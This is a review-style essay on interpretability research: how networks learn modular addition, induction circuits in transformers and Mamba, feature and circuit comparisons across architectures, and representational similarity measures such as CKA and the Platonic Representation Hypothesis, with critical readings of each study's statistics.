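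According to McCracken and colleagues, *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proved that Gromov's solution has the largest possible *margin*, which is the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer for weights of a given size. The solution uses every frequency, as fully connected networks with fixed inputs do, so it doesn't describe Nanda and colleagues' transformer, which used five frequencies out of 56. The proof also covers only the end point of training, not how a network gets there.

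*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) calculates the gradient for units that square their input. Suppose such a unit starts with a random mixture of waves. While the network still gives all answers about the same probability, the gradient adds each wave to the unit's output weights in proportion to the square of the wave's strength. A wave that starts out twice as strong is therefore added in four times the amount, so its advantage grows. This doesn't guarantee that the unit ends up with one frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) describes cases in which a single-unit network doesn't, under several versions of gradient descent.

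*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes training from start to finish for the same type of network when it starts from very small weights. The loss falls in steps. Between drops, inactive units slowly turn toward the most useful direction available. Then one of them grows quickly, the network acquires a feature, and the loss drops to the next plateau. In modular addition, the network learns waves one after another, in order of their strength. The method approximates training by treating turning and growing as separate stages. Kunin and colleagues proved that this approximation becomes exact for a simpler, linear kind of network as the starting weights shrink to zero.

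In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) extended the result from pairs of numbers to longer sequences and from modular addition to all finite groups. They proved that networks with one hidden layer and very small starting weights learn one irreducible representation at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs encode the operations. This predicts features from the task and the starting conditions, as a theory of training should. However, if the encoding contains every frequency equally, as a list of zeros with a single 1 does, the order must depend on the random starting weights instead, which would fit the variation that Chughtai and colleagues observed.

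These derivations cover much less than the experiments do, because all of them concern networks with one hidden layer and no attention. Such networks need a width that grows exponentially with k to learn sequences of k operations perfectly. Marchetti and colleagues showed that other architectures can be far more efficient. A recurrent network can combine the operations one by one in k steps, and a deep network can combine neighbouring pairs in parallel, so that 16 operations take about four layers. But they constructed these solutions by hand and did not prove that training finds them. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) still describes a full theoretical account of modular addition in transformers as difficult.

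### From remainders to language models

Nanda and colleagues pointed out that their analysis took extensive manual work on a network with one task and one circuit, whereas larger models solve harder tasks with many circuits. They could also run the network on every possible input, which nobody can do for text.

An investigator who knows the right answers in advance still has to choose the right mathematics. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines a transformer that multiplies modulo 113 and finds that it turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 5, for example, the powers of 2 repeat in the cycle 2, 4, 3, 1. To multiply 3 by 4, one can add their exponents, 3 and 2, to get 5, which is equivalent to 1 because the cycle has length four. The answer is 2¹ = 2. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the transformer's vectors show a few clean waves, as in networks that add. In the usual order,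 the vectors look like a mixture of all frequencies, and earlier findings of this kind suggested that networks multiply by a less interpretable method than they add. Mathematicians have long known how to turn multiplication into addition this way, but an investigator studying irony or legal reasoning may have no such trick to look up.

Chughtai and colleagues argue that if strong universality fails even for small networks, studying one model in detail is not enough to understand others. They still hope for a "periodic table" of features to look for, even if each model uses only some of them. One model may also contain several methods for the same task. Zhong and colleagues found networks that ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza side by side, and signs that others combined it with the Clock. A language model has far more room for such duplicates, so finding one circuit that adds would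 not rule out others.

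## Circuits found in transformers and looked for in state-space models

The fully connected networks and transformers that learned modular addition both have ReLU layers. A harder test is to look for a mechanism in an architecture that lacks the parts in which researchers described it. For example, state-space models have no attention heads.

### Induction heads

One of the best-known circuits in language models continues repeated sequences. Suppose a transformer has read "plum fig kiwi plum". A sensible guess for the next word is "fig", because "fig" followed "plum" the last time. Two attention heads in different layers can produce this guess:

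1. In an earlier layer, a *previous-token head* adds information about each word to the vector of the word after it. The vector for "fig" now also records that "plum" came before it.
2. In a later layer, an *induction head* computes a query from the final "plum". This query matches the key of any position that "plum" precedes, which here is the position of "fig".
3. The scores become shares of attention. If the matching position scores 5 and the other three score 0, it receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 3), or 98%.
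4. The head copies the identity of the word at that position into the last vector, which raises the probability of "fig".

The circuit works for any words, even in sequences absent from the training data. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) credits Olsson and others with much of the original evidence. In 2022 they found induction heads in transformers of various sizes, usually at similar relative depths. Some of these heads also match words that are related rather than identical, so they might contribute to *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Researchers disagree about how directly the heads are involved.

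A state-space model can't look back at the position of "fig", so it has to store the useful pair in advance. If its memory had a slot for each word, the model could write "fig" into the slot for "plum" when it reads "fig", then read that slot when "plum" appears again. A real memory has a fixed size, so with enough different words the slots must overlap. Writing to the right slot also requires information about the previous word, and Mamba has a short convolution that mixes each token with the few before it. In 2024, Junxuan Wang and others reported an induction circuit in Mamba with a structure analogous to the transformer's. One difference was that Mamba wrote information about a token into its memory one position late. The delay suits the task, since the pair isn't complete until the second word arrives.

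The two designs are also closer mathematically than they look. Substituting the basic state-space equations into each other gives

yₜ = C B xₜ + C A B xₜ₋₁ + C A² B xₜ₋₂ + …

The output is thus a weighted sum over earlier tokens, as in attention. If A is 0.9 and the other two are 1, a token 10 places back has a weight of 0.35 and a token 50 places back has a weight of 0.005. Unlike attention weights, these weights don't add up to one, and they fade with distance unless the model adjusts A, as Mamba does. Researchers can use these weights to apply some attention-based methods to Mamba.

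### Comparing features

To compare features, researchers first have to extract them, and most now use *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and describes each vector of activity h as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Training minimizes the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty, λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …). Suppose the activity of two units is (3, 4), and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions reproduce the activity with coefficients of 3 and 4, which add up to 7. The third reproduces it alone with a coefficient of 5, so the penalty is smaller. In this way the dictionary can contain more features than the network has units. Barez and colleagues warn that an accurate reconstruction doesn't prove that the network computes with these features, and that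 a feature with a clear meaning may have no effect on the output.

Wang and others used sparse autoencoders to compare Mamba-130m with a transformer from the Pythia family. They matched features by the correlation between their activities and found broad agreement. In September 2026, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues made a similar comparison with the smaller Pythia-70m in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*. They ran both models on the same 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and took features from the middle of each network, 12,288 from Mamba and 32,768 from Pythia. For each pair of features, they calculated the *Jaccard similarity*, which is the number of tokens on which both were active divided by the number on which at least one was. It is 1 for features that are always active together and 0 for features that never are. They then found the most similar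 Pythia feature for every Mamba feature.

For 12,285 of the Mamba features, or 99.98%, the best partner had a similarity above 0.35, which Nagaraj and colleagues count as strong alignment. These results don't support their conclusion that the two models have nearly identical features. No pair scored above 0.412. If two features are active equally often, a similarity of 0.412 means that each is active on 58% of the tokens where the other is, and 0.35 means 52%. These are the best matches among 32,768 candidates, and several Mamba features may share the same partner.

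The similarity that chance alone would produce is also unclear. Two unrelated features that are each active on 1% of tokens would have a similarity of about 0.005, but if each were active on half of all tokens, it would be 0.33. Nagaraj and colleagues set their threshold after seeing the scores and acknowledge that they have no baseline from random pairs. Nearly all the scores lie between 0.35 and 0.41, although one would expect a mixture of excellent and poor matches. That narrow range may come from the method rather than the models.

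Only three Mamba features fell below the threshold. One responded to the "External links" heading near the end of Wikipedia articles and another to slashes in web addresses. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that such features mark places where Mamba resets its memory. The third responded to several unrelated things, including slashes, the hyphen in "K-12" and capital letters inside a Spanish phrase, while its Pythia partner responded only to the line break after a time in a table. They suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that Mamba's limited memory forces it to combine rare formatting features. But the Mamba dictionary was also less than half the size of the Pythia one, and that difference alone could cause features to merge.

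### Similar activity, different function

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, February 2026) seems to contradict this result. It reports an activation similarity of 0.78 between Mamba and transformer circuits but a functional similarity of only 0.23. It also reports that only 5% of features are transferable between the architectures, and concludes that features that look alike often encode different information.

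The conclusion is plausible. Two features could be active on the same words while one raises the probability of a noun and the other lowers it. A comparison based only on when features are active, like that of Nagaraj and colleagues, would count them as a match, so both studies could be right.

However, the passage that reports these scores doesn't define them, so readers can't tell whether 0.23 is low, or even on the same scale as 0.78. (A separate score of 78% in the same passage measures how consistently Mamba's own circuits respond to different kinds of text.) Mohan and colleagues mostly compared Mamba-130M with GPT-2 Small, two models trained on different text, so some of the difference may come from the data. The scores are a good reason to test function separately from activity, but weak evidence about how far the architectures differ.

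### Several sets of heads for one behaviour

Researchers usually test what part of a network does by disabling it. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, June 2026) applied this test to a behaviour that transformers and state-space models seem to share. Many attention heads in transformers give a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. A common explanation is that a head's attention shares must add up to one, so the attention has to go somewhere even when no token is useful. In Mamba, a gate sets how strongly each token writes to memory, and it opens unusually wide for line breaks and for the marker at the start of a text. Jiang and Zhang call this the *state sink*. The resemblance is only partial, because Mamba's gate values don't have to add up to a fixed total.

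In the first version of Mamba, each channel (one number in a layer's vector) has its own gate. Mamba-2 groups channels into heads that share a gate. Jiang and Zhang selected two sets of Mamba-2 heads. Set A contained heads whose gates responded strongly to the opening marker but not to the other kinds of token they tested. Set B contained the heads with the highest gate activity. In the model with 2.7 billion weights, each set had 254 heads, and only 13 were in both. The table shows how much the loss rose when they silenced each set, compared with silencing random sets of the same size. A rise of 1.7 means the probability of the right token fell by a factor of about 5.5.

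| Model and predicted tokens | Set A | Set B | A without shared heads | B without shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion weights, start of text | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3 billion weights, line breaks | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7 billion weights, start of text | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7 billion weights, line breaks | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

An investigator who had found only one of the sets might have called it the circuit for this behaviour. The shared heads account for part of the effect, but in every row at least one set still matters without them. Set A also affects retrieval as well as the loss. The larger model retrieved a fact from a 1,024-token text in all 30 trials, but in none when set A was silenced. Silencing a random set of the same size did no harm.

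The signal used to identify the heads also accounted for little of their effect on the loss. Changing the input to the gates of set A raised the loss by at most 0.16, while silencing the output of the same heads raised it by between 1.5 and 7.3. The choice of heads also depended on the measure used. Jiang and Zhang had predicted that at least three of four other measures of the state sink would identify largely the same units, with a Jaccard similarity above 0.4. The actual values were 0.07 to 0.15, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance.

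These experiments don't show that Mamba-2 has several complete circuits for the same job, because removing either set could break the behaviour even if both belong to one larger mechanism. To show that the sets are alternatives, one would have to keep only one set at a time and check that the behaviour survives. The many XOR circuits that Méloux and colleagues found do pass this test. Their network was fully connected, so several circuits can do the same job in architectures other than Mamba-2's.

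Either kind of non-uniqueness makes it hard to claim that the same circuit recurs in another model. If two models contain the same two sets of parts, an investigator who finds one set in the first model and the other set in the second would wrongly conclude that the models differ. Investigators can also easily find false matches. If each model has ten candidate circuits, there are 100 pairs to compare. If unrelated circuits look alike 2% of the time and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 87%. To make a convincing comparison, investigators therefore have to search both models with several methods and decide in advance what counts as a match.

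### What it means for a finding to generalize

Trott proposes five ways in which components of two models can correspond:

- *Functional*: they do the same job.
- *Developmental*: they appear at a similar point in training.
- *Positional*: they sit at a similar depth.
- *Relational*: they connect to other components in a similar way.
- *Configurational*: they correspond to similar regions or shapes in the space of weights or activities.

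Induction heads in different transformers correspond in the first four ways. For Mamba, the result of Wang and others supports a functional correspondence and partly supports a relational one, since one operation supplies the previous token and another uses it. It does not show whether the circuit appears at the same point in training. This description is more informative than saying that Mamba "has induction heads", which is literally false.

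Trott tested the scheme on heads that attend to the preceding token, as the first head in an induction circuit does. He used Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds each. At 16 points in training, he scored each head by the average share of attention it gave to the preceding token. In all four sizes, strong heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve over training time accounted for 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score. Larger models developed such heads somewhat earlier and reached higher peak scores. The depth of the heads varied considerably more than the timing of their emergence.

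Even among near-identical transformers, a finding can generalize in one respect but not another. The models all came from one family and were trained on the same data, so the regular timing may not extend to other architectures. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, which he notes does not establish what they do.

### Transferring a circuit

In April 2026, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, went beyond comparing circuits and tried to predict a large model's circuit from a small one's. They score how much each attention head and MLP in the small model matters for a task. A matrix W converts these scores into scores for the large model's components:

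predicted scores = small model's scores × W

For Llama-3 models with 1 and 3 billion weights, W converts 528 scores into 700. A further function turns each predicted score into a number m between 0 and 1. The researchers then run the large model on an altered prompt that lacks the information needed for the task, and replace each component's activity with

m × (activity on the original prompt) + (1 − m) × (activity on the altered prompt)

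Training adjusts W until this mixture restores the model's original predictions with as little total m as possible. The learned matrix can then predict circuits for a task that wasn't used in training.

To evaluate a circuit, Shao and colleagues keep more and more of its components and average how much of the model's performance returns. Their best scores on multiple-choice questions were:

| Models | Untrained matrix | Transferred circuit | Circuit found directly in the large model |
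|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1 to 3 billion weights | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3, 1 to 8 billion weights | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 |

The reported recovery is 103% for the first result and 28% for the last. But the transferred circuits for the two Llama pairs scored about the same, and the first pair's percentage is high because the direct search did badly on that model. Almost nothing transferred on the Qwen pair, since even an untrained matrix would "recover" 23% there.

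When Shao and colleagues shuffled the small model's scores, performance on most tasks fell close to that of the untrained matrix, so the small model supplied useful information. This doesn't show that the two models have the same circuits, because W was trained through experiments on the large model. The formula doesn't require attention heads, so one could try using the method to go from a transformer to Mamba, but they tested it only within two families of transformers. The method had trouble with two sizes of Qwen, which suggests that a change of architecture would be difficult.

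### Starting again or carrying over

The difficulty of matching circuits might suggest that interpretability has to start again with each architecture, and the change from Mamba to Mamba-2 supports this view. The channels that Jiang and Zhang's probe selected in Mamba carried the effect on predictions at the start of a text, but using the probe as a shortcut to find such channels failed in Mamba-2. Setting the gate's input to zero is also a different test in each model, despite the shared name, because it removes a built-in constant in Mamba but leaves it in place in Mamba-2.

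The opposing view is that the methods carry over, along with some findings. The basic methods clearly do, since a sparse autoencoder needs only vectors of activity and researchers can silence parts of any network. Jiang and Zhang cite researchers who located facts in Mamba's middle layers with a method adapted from work on transformers, and others who traced a grammatical circuit in the model. Mohan and colleagues used such tools to find a bottleneck in one of Mamba's layers. They report that amplifying activity there improved the performance of several state-space models by an average of 8.27% across six benchmarks. However, their figures are not fully consistent. The text reports the largest gain on a test of following instructions, but one table shows accuracy on that test unchanged at 72.5% after steering that layer.

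The second view has the better evidence, as long as it is about methods and broad descriptions of function rather than lists of parts. Researchers who know about induction know what to look for in a new architecture, but they still have to find and test the parts responsible for it. Barez and colleagues reach a compatible judgement in their November 2026 survey, where they find support for weak universality but less for the strong version. They list transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems. They also report that Wu and others added to the dispute over networks trained on group operations in 2025, by showing that the accounts of Chughtai and colleagues and of Stander and colleagues were both incomplete and offering a broader one.

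The state-space models in these studies are small, with at most 2.8 billion weights, and none of the comparisons covers the hybrids that are now common. In a hybrid, the attention layers might handle induction by themselves, so the Mamba layers would not need to learn it.

Jiang and Zhang make one prediction that treats the architecture as a variable. They expect probes to be misleading where one gate controls many separately computed channels, and reliable where each channel has its own gate. They found no comparable overlapping sets in four Pythia transformers, which fits the prediction, but Mamba and Mamba-2 also differ in other ways that could explain the result. Checking a new architecture takes only two extra runs. One selects heads in two different ways, removes the shared heads from each set, and silences the heads that remain.

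## Whether different architectures learn the same representations

Matching circuits part by part is difficult even between two transformers. Researchers can instead make a coarser comparison by checking whether two networks represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. If this were true of networks with very different designs, the finding would hold across architectures. The result depends heavily on how researchers measure the match.

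### Comparing networks whose units don't correspond

Unit 5 of one network has no special connection with unit 5 of another, and the two networks may not have the same number of units. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, avoid this problem by showing both networks the same n inputs and making a table for each network of how similar its activity is for every pair of inputs. The two tables can be compared because they are the same size, however many units each network has.

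Their measure is *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). To calculate it, one first subtracts each unit's average, so that its activities add up to zero. The similarity Kᵢⱼ of inputs i and j is then a dot product: multiply the two activities of each unit and add up the results. If L is the table for the other network,

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over the whole table. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes the score as the cosine of the angle between the two tables. It ranges from 0 to 1.

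Suppose that networks A, B and C have one unit each and respond to three inputs as follows:

| Inputs compared | A: (1, 0, −1) | B: (2, 0, −2) | C: (1, −2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 with itself | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 with itself | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 with itself | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 and 3 | −1 | −4 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Pairs of different inputs count twice, because the full table contains both Kᵢⱼ and Kⱼᵢ. For A and B, the numerator is 4 + 4 + 2 × 4 = 16 and the denominator is √(4 × 64) = 16, so the score is 1. For A and C, the numerator is 1 + 1 − 2 × 1 = 0, so the score is 0. A puts inputs 1 and 3 at opposite ends, while C gives them the same activity and separates input 2 from both.

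If another network split A's signal between two units, with activities (0.6, 0, −0.6) and (0.8, 0, −0.8), its table would be the same as A's and the score would again be 1. CKA ignores rotations like this and overall scaling. Kornblith and colleagues chose not to make it ignore all reversible linear changes, which include stretching a single direction, because a measure that did would give the same result for all networks with at least as many independent directions of activity as there are inputs. Using CKA, they could identify corresponding layers in networks that started from different random weights. They also found that early layers, but not later ones, learned similar representations from different datasets.

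Two networks can get a high score and still represent some inputs differently. Suppose two networks have two units each and see four inputs. The first unit's activities are (3, −1, −1, −1) in both networks, while the second unit's are (0, 1, −1, 0) in one network and (0, 1, 1, −2) in the other. The first network represents inputs 2 and 3 differently and the second represents them identically, but the networks score 0.88 because both put input 1 far from the rest and large distances dominate the sums. Other measures miss other kinds of differences. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, by Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, points out that common measures often disagree even about whether networks that differ only in their random initialization learn similar representations.

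### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared pairs of networks using a measure that ignores exact distances. For each input, they listed the k nearest neighbours in each network and calculated the share that the two lists had in common. The score is the average of these shares.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) compared how 78 vision models with various architectures, training objectives and datasets represent pictures. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks represented pictures in similar ways, while weak models varied more. But because architecture, objective and data all varied together, the experiment can't separate the effect of architecture from the other two.

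Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to share more neighbours with the vision models, and more detailed captions raised the agreement. The highest score was 0.16, which means that an average of 1.6 out of ten nearest neighbours matched. With about a thousand pictures, unrelated networks would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a sign of major differences.

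Huh and colleagues' Platonic representation hypothesis is that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and captions are like shadows of the same events, so a network trained on either could recover the same structure. Huh and colleagues expect more varied data and tasks to drive the convergence because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. They expect larger models to drive it too, because a larger model is more likely to be able to express the best representation. A bias towards simplicity narrows the choice further.

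They also show how data alone could determine a representation. Consider a network that learns to tell observations that occur close together from randomly chosen pairs. If it does this as well as possible, the dot product of its activities for a and b is, apart from a constant,

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

If a and b each make up 10% of observations, they would occur together in 1% of pairs by chance. If they actually occur together in 4%, their pointwise mutual information is the log of the ratio, log 4, or about 1.4. This value is the same whether a and b are observed as pictures or as words, and the formula doesn't depend on an architecture. In a test with colours, Huh and colleagues found that co-occurrence in pictures and in text produced roughly the same arrangement of colours, which also resembled human perception.

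The derivation assumes that each event has exactly one picture and one description. Huh and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic, since no picture conveys the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks' representations align but argues that the appeal to Plato is unmotivated, because an underlying reality isn't a representation and so representations couldn't converge to it. The empirical claim doesn't depend on this point, since networks could come to resemble each other by fitting the same statistics, whatever those statistics reveal about the world.

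### Diffusion models that draw the same picture

Researchers have varied the architecture and the data of diffusion models separately. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. It generates a new picture by starting with pure noise and removing a little at a time. If the procedure adds no further randomness, the starting noise determines the picture.

In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on the same dataset, CIFAR-10, but with different architectures and training details. Some models were built from convolutional networks called U-Nets and others from transformers. The researchers gave each pair of models the same 10,000 noise patterns and used an image-matching network to test whether the resulting pictures were near copies. Among seven models, even the least similar pair produced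 near copies about 70% of the time.

When Zhang and colleagues used the models to fill in missing parts of pictures, models with the same architecture still agreed with each other, but agreement between U-Nets and transformers fell noticeably. One reason they suggest is that this task gives the networks inputs unlike any they trained on. If so, the two architectures have different inductive biases that were not apparent on inputs similar to the training data.

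In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and varied the data. They trained separate U-Nets on two collections of faces with no pictures in common. With up to 100 pictures per collection, the networks reproduced their training pictures. With 100,000 per collection, they generated nearly identical faces from the same noise, and these faces no longer resembled pictures in either collection.

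Kadkhodaie and colleagues credit the networks' inductive bias, because 100,000 pictures are far too few to determine an arbitrary distribution over pictures. They found that the networks removed noise by shrinking wave-like patterns that followed the contours of each picture. The networks still partly used this method on artificial images for which it was not the best, and the data can't explain why.

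A third experiment varied both. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, trained a U-Net and a transformer on each of two separate sets of 30,000 faces, and all four networks drew similar pictures from the same noise. A simple formula, which uses only the average picture and how pixels vary together, already predicted much of the result. Suppose that faces vary along some direction, such as overall brightness, with variance v, and that the noise has variance σ². The best linear method keeps the fraction

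v / (v + σ²)

of a noisy picture's deviation from the average. With σ² = 1, it keeps 90% if v is 9 and half if v is 1. Two large samples of faces have nearly the same averages and variances, so the formula gives nearly the same pictures for both. When Wang and colleagues divided the data so that these statistics differed, the networks agreed much less.

Networks agreed more on pictures that were close to the formula's prediction, which favours an explanation in terms of data. But the correlation was only 0.24, so closeness accounts for about 6% of the variation in agreement, and the explanation is only partial.

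All three experiments compare generated pictures rather than internal activity. The data determine the best way to remove noise, so any two networks that do it nearly perfectly must produce nearly the same picture. The data don't constrain other kinds of generator in this way, and Zhang and colleagues found that they rarely agreed. Even networks with identical outputs can have different representations. The counting and difference networks for XOR give the same outputs for all four inputs, but the CKA between their hidden units is only 0.04.

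### Similarity that arises by chance

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* compares activity directly, but some of the similarity found this way may be spurious. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises this possibility on philosophical grounds, and Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) measured the effect in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

One source is width. If two networks have d units each and their activities for n inputs are unrelated random numbers, their CKA is still about

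d / (d + n)

With 1,024 inputs, two models with nothing in common get a similarity score of 0.5 if they have 1,024 units and 0.89 if they have 8,192, so wider models look more alike. Depth can also inflate the score, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers offer 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers offer 2,304, so deeper models have more chances to match by luck.

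Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the data so that captions no longer match their pictures. They repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers, on many shuffled versions and find a score τ that the shuffled data rarely exceed. A raw score s then becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. If τ is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and calculated how strongly each measure of similarity rose with the language model's ability:

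| Measure | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (how well one set of activities fits the other after rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

As models improve, their representations therefore become more similar in which inputs are neighbours, but there is little evidence that their overall arrangements of the inputs converge. The distances between neighbours also differ across models. Gröger and colleagues call the weaker claim, that only neighbour relationships converge, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student. They regard it as a refinement of the original hypothesis rather than a refutation.

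In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues objected that this comparison mixes two differences. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. They therefore built a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, they connected all n inputs by n − 1 links with the smallest possible total length, then counted the links that two networks shared. After the same correction for chance, this overlap also generally rose with model capacity. When they also required the shared links or neighbours to have similar distances, the trend weakened both globally and locally.

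The objection is sound, but their measure isn't purely global. The shortest set of links always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of all the links, so the overlap could rise partly because of local agreement. Their stricter tests of distance are also so demanding that it isn't surprising that agreement nearly vanishes. If two networks place a pair of inputs at distances that differ by 10%, the pair counts for 0.91 in the most tolerant setting and less than 0.0001 in the next one.

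All the models in Gröger and colleagues' comparison, including the vision models, are transformers, so agreement between image and text models is evidence about changing the data rather than the architecture. Results from small recurrent networks give less support to universality. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared several recurrent architectures on three simple tasks. On each task, representations clustered by architecture, according to both CKA and a related measure.

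### Before and after the decision

Language models could also represent a problem in the same way and then solve it differently. In May 2026, Usama and Chang tested this in *Convergence Without Understanding*, using 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Their main comparison covered 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. For each model, they trained a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to predict from a layer's activity whether the model would answer correctly. They treated the first layer at which the probe beat chance as the point of decision.

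The average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. Usama and Chang conclude that models encode their input in similar ways but reason about it differently. The drop appeared in nearly every pair of models and fits Kornblith and colleagues' finding that early layers are more alike. But Usama and Chang also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another analysis, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

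Learning may also explain little of the high similarity before the decision. Untrained versions of the models were more alike (0.864) than the trained ones (0.612). The models are all transformers given the same text, which evidently makes them quite similar before training begins. Chance probably inflates the scores as well, since the models have thousands of units per layer and Usama and Chang did not use Gröger and colleagues' correction. But neighbour overlap, which chance affects much less, was also higher for untrained models (0.592 against 0.435), so training seems to have made these models less alike.

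The models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on those that most of them solved (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with a similarity of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so successful models must use similar ones. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

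Usama and Chang also looked for shared features that have no effect on the answer. A probe trained on one model was right 66% of the time when predicting whether another model would answer correctly, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time. Removing the directions the probe relied on changed only 1.5% of a model's answers, or 5.5% in a second test on problems that at least ten models had solved. They infer that the models share information about correctness without using it. But the probe had found very little shared information, so removing it could hardly have had a large effect.

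In another experiment, Usama and Chang silenced one attention head at a time on 30 problems that the model had answered correctly. In four models that they classify as having ordinary attention, silencing the most influential head changed between 43% and 63% of the answers. In two models with grouped-query attention, where heads share keys and values, it changed 20%. If the attention design caused this difference, two models could have similar representations but divide computation among their heads quite differently, and CKA would not detect it. The evidence that the design caused it is weak, because the six models also differ in size and training, and the classification looks wrong for at least the two Qwen-2.5 models, which also use grouped-query attention.

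### What agreement would allow researchers to conclude

If better experiments did find the same representation in every architecture trained on the same data, this could support a theory of data, since the data would be what the networks had in common. Huh and colleagues' formula shows how such a theory might work. It predicts similarities from co-occurrence and has no term for the network. But it describes the best possible representation and assumes that the network reaches it. Kadkhodaie and colleagues' networks had the same architecture and still produced different results when each was trained on only 100 pictures. Both the learner and the data affect how many examples a network needs before what it learns stops depending on the particular sample.

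Agreement between architectures would support a general theory of learning most strongly when the data allow many solutions and different architectures still learn the same one. The diffusion experiments come closest to this. A finite set of faces permits many ways of generating new ones, and U-Nets and transformers learned nearly the same way. They differed on missing parts of pictures, which suggests that they share only some of their inductive bias. A theory that held across architectures would have to predict both results.

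Researchers who study trained models may care more about whether a finding in one network applies to another. If two networks had a CKA of exactly 1, the activity of one would be a rotated and rescaled copy of the other's. Every direction that encodes a feature in one network would then have a counterpart in the other, although single units might not. A lower CKA does not guarantee this, and neither does a neighbour overlap of 0.16.

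*Model stitching* is a more direct test. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple trained layer and check whether the combination still works. Huh and colleagues recount that in 2015 Lenc and Vedaldi did this with convolutional networks, one trained to recognize objects and the other places. The combinations performed well, especially when joined at early layers. Usama and Chang therefore expect findings about how models process their input to transfer between architectures, and findings about later reasoning mostly not to. This is a sensible guide to where to look first, but a successful stitch shows only that the second network's later layers can use the first network's activity, and the first network's own later layers may use it differently.
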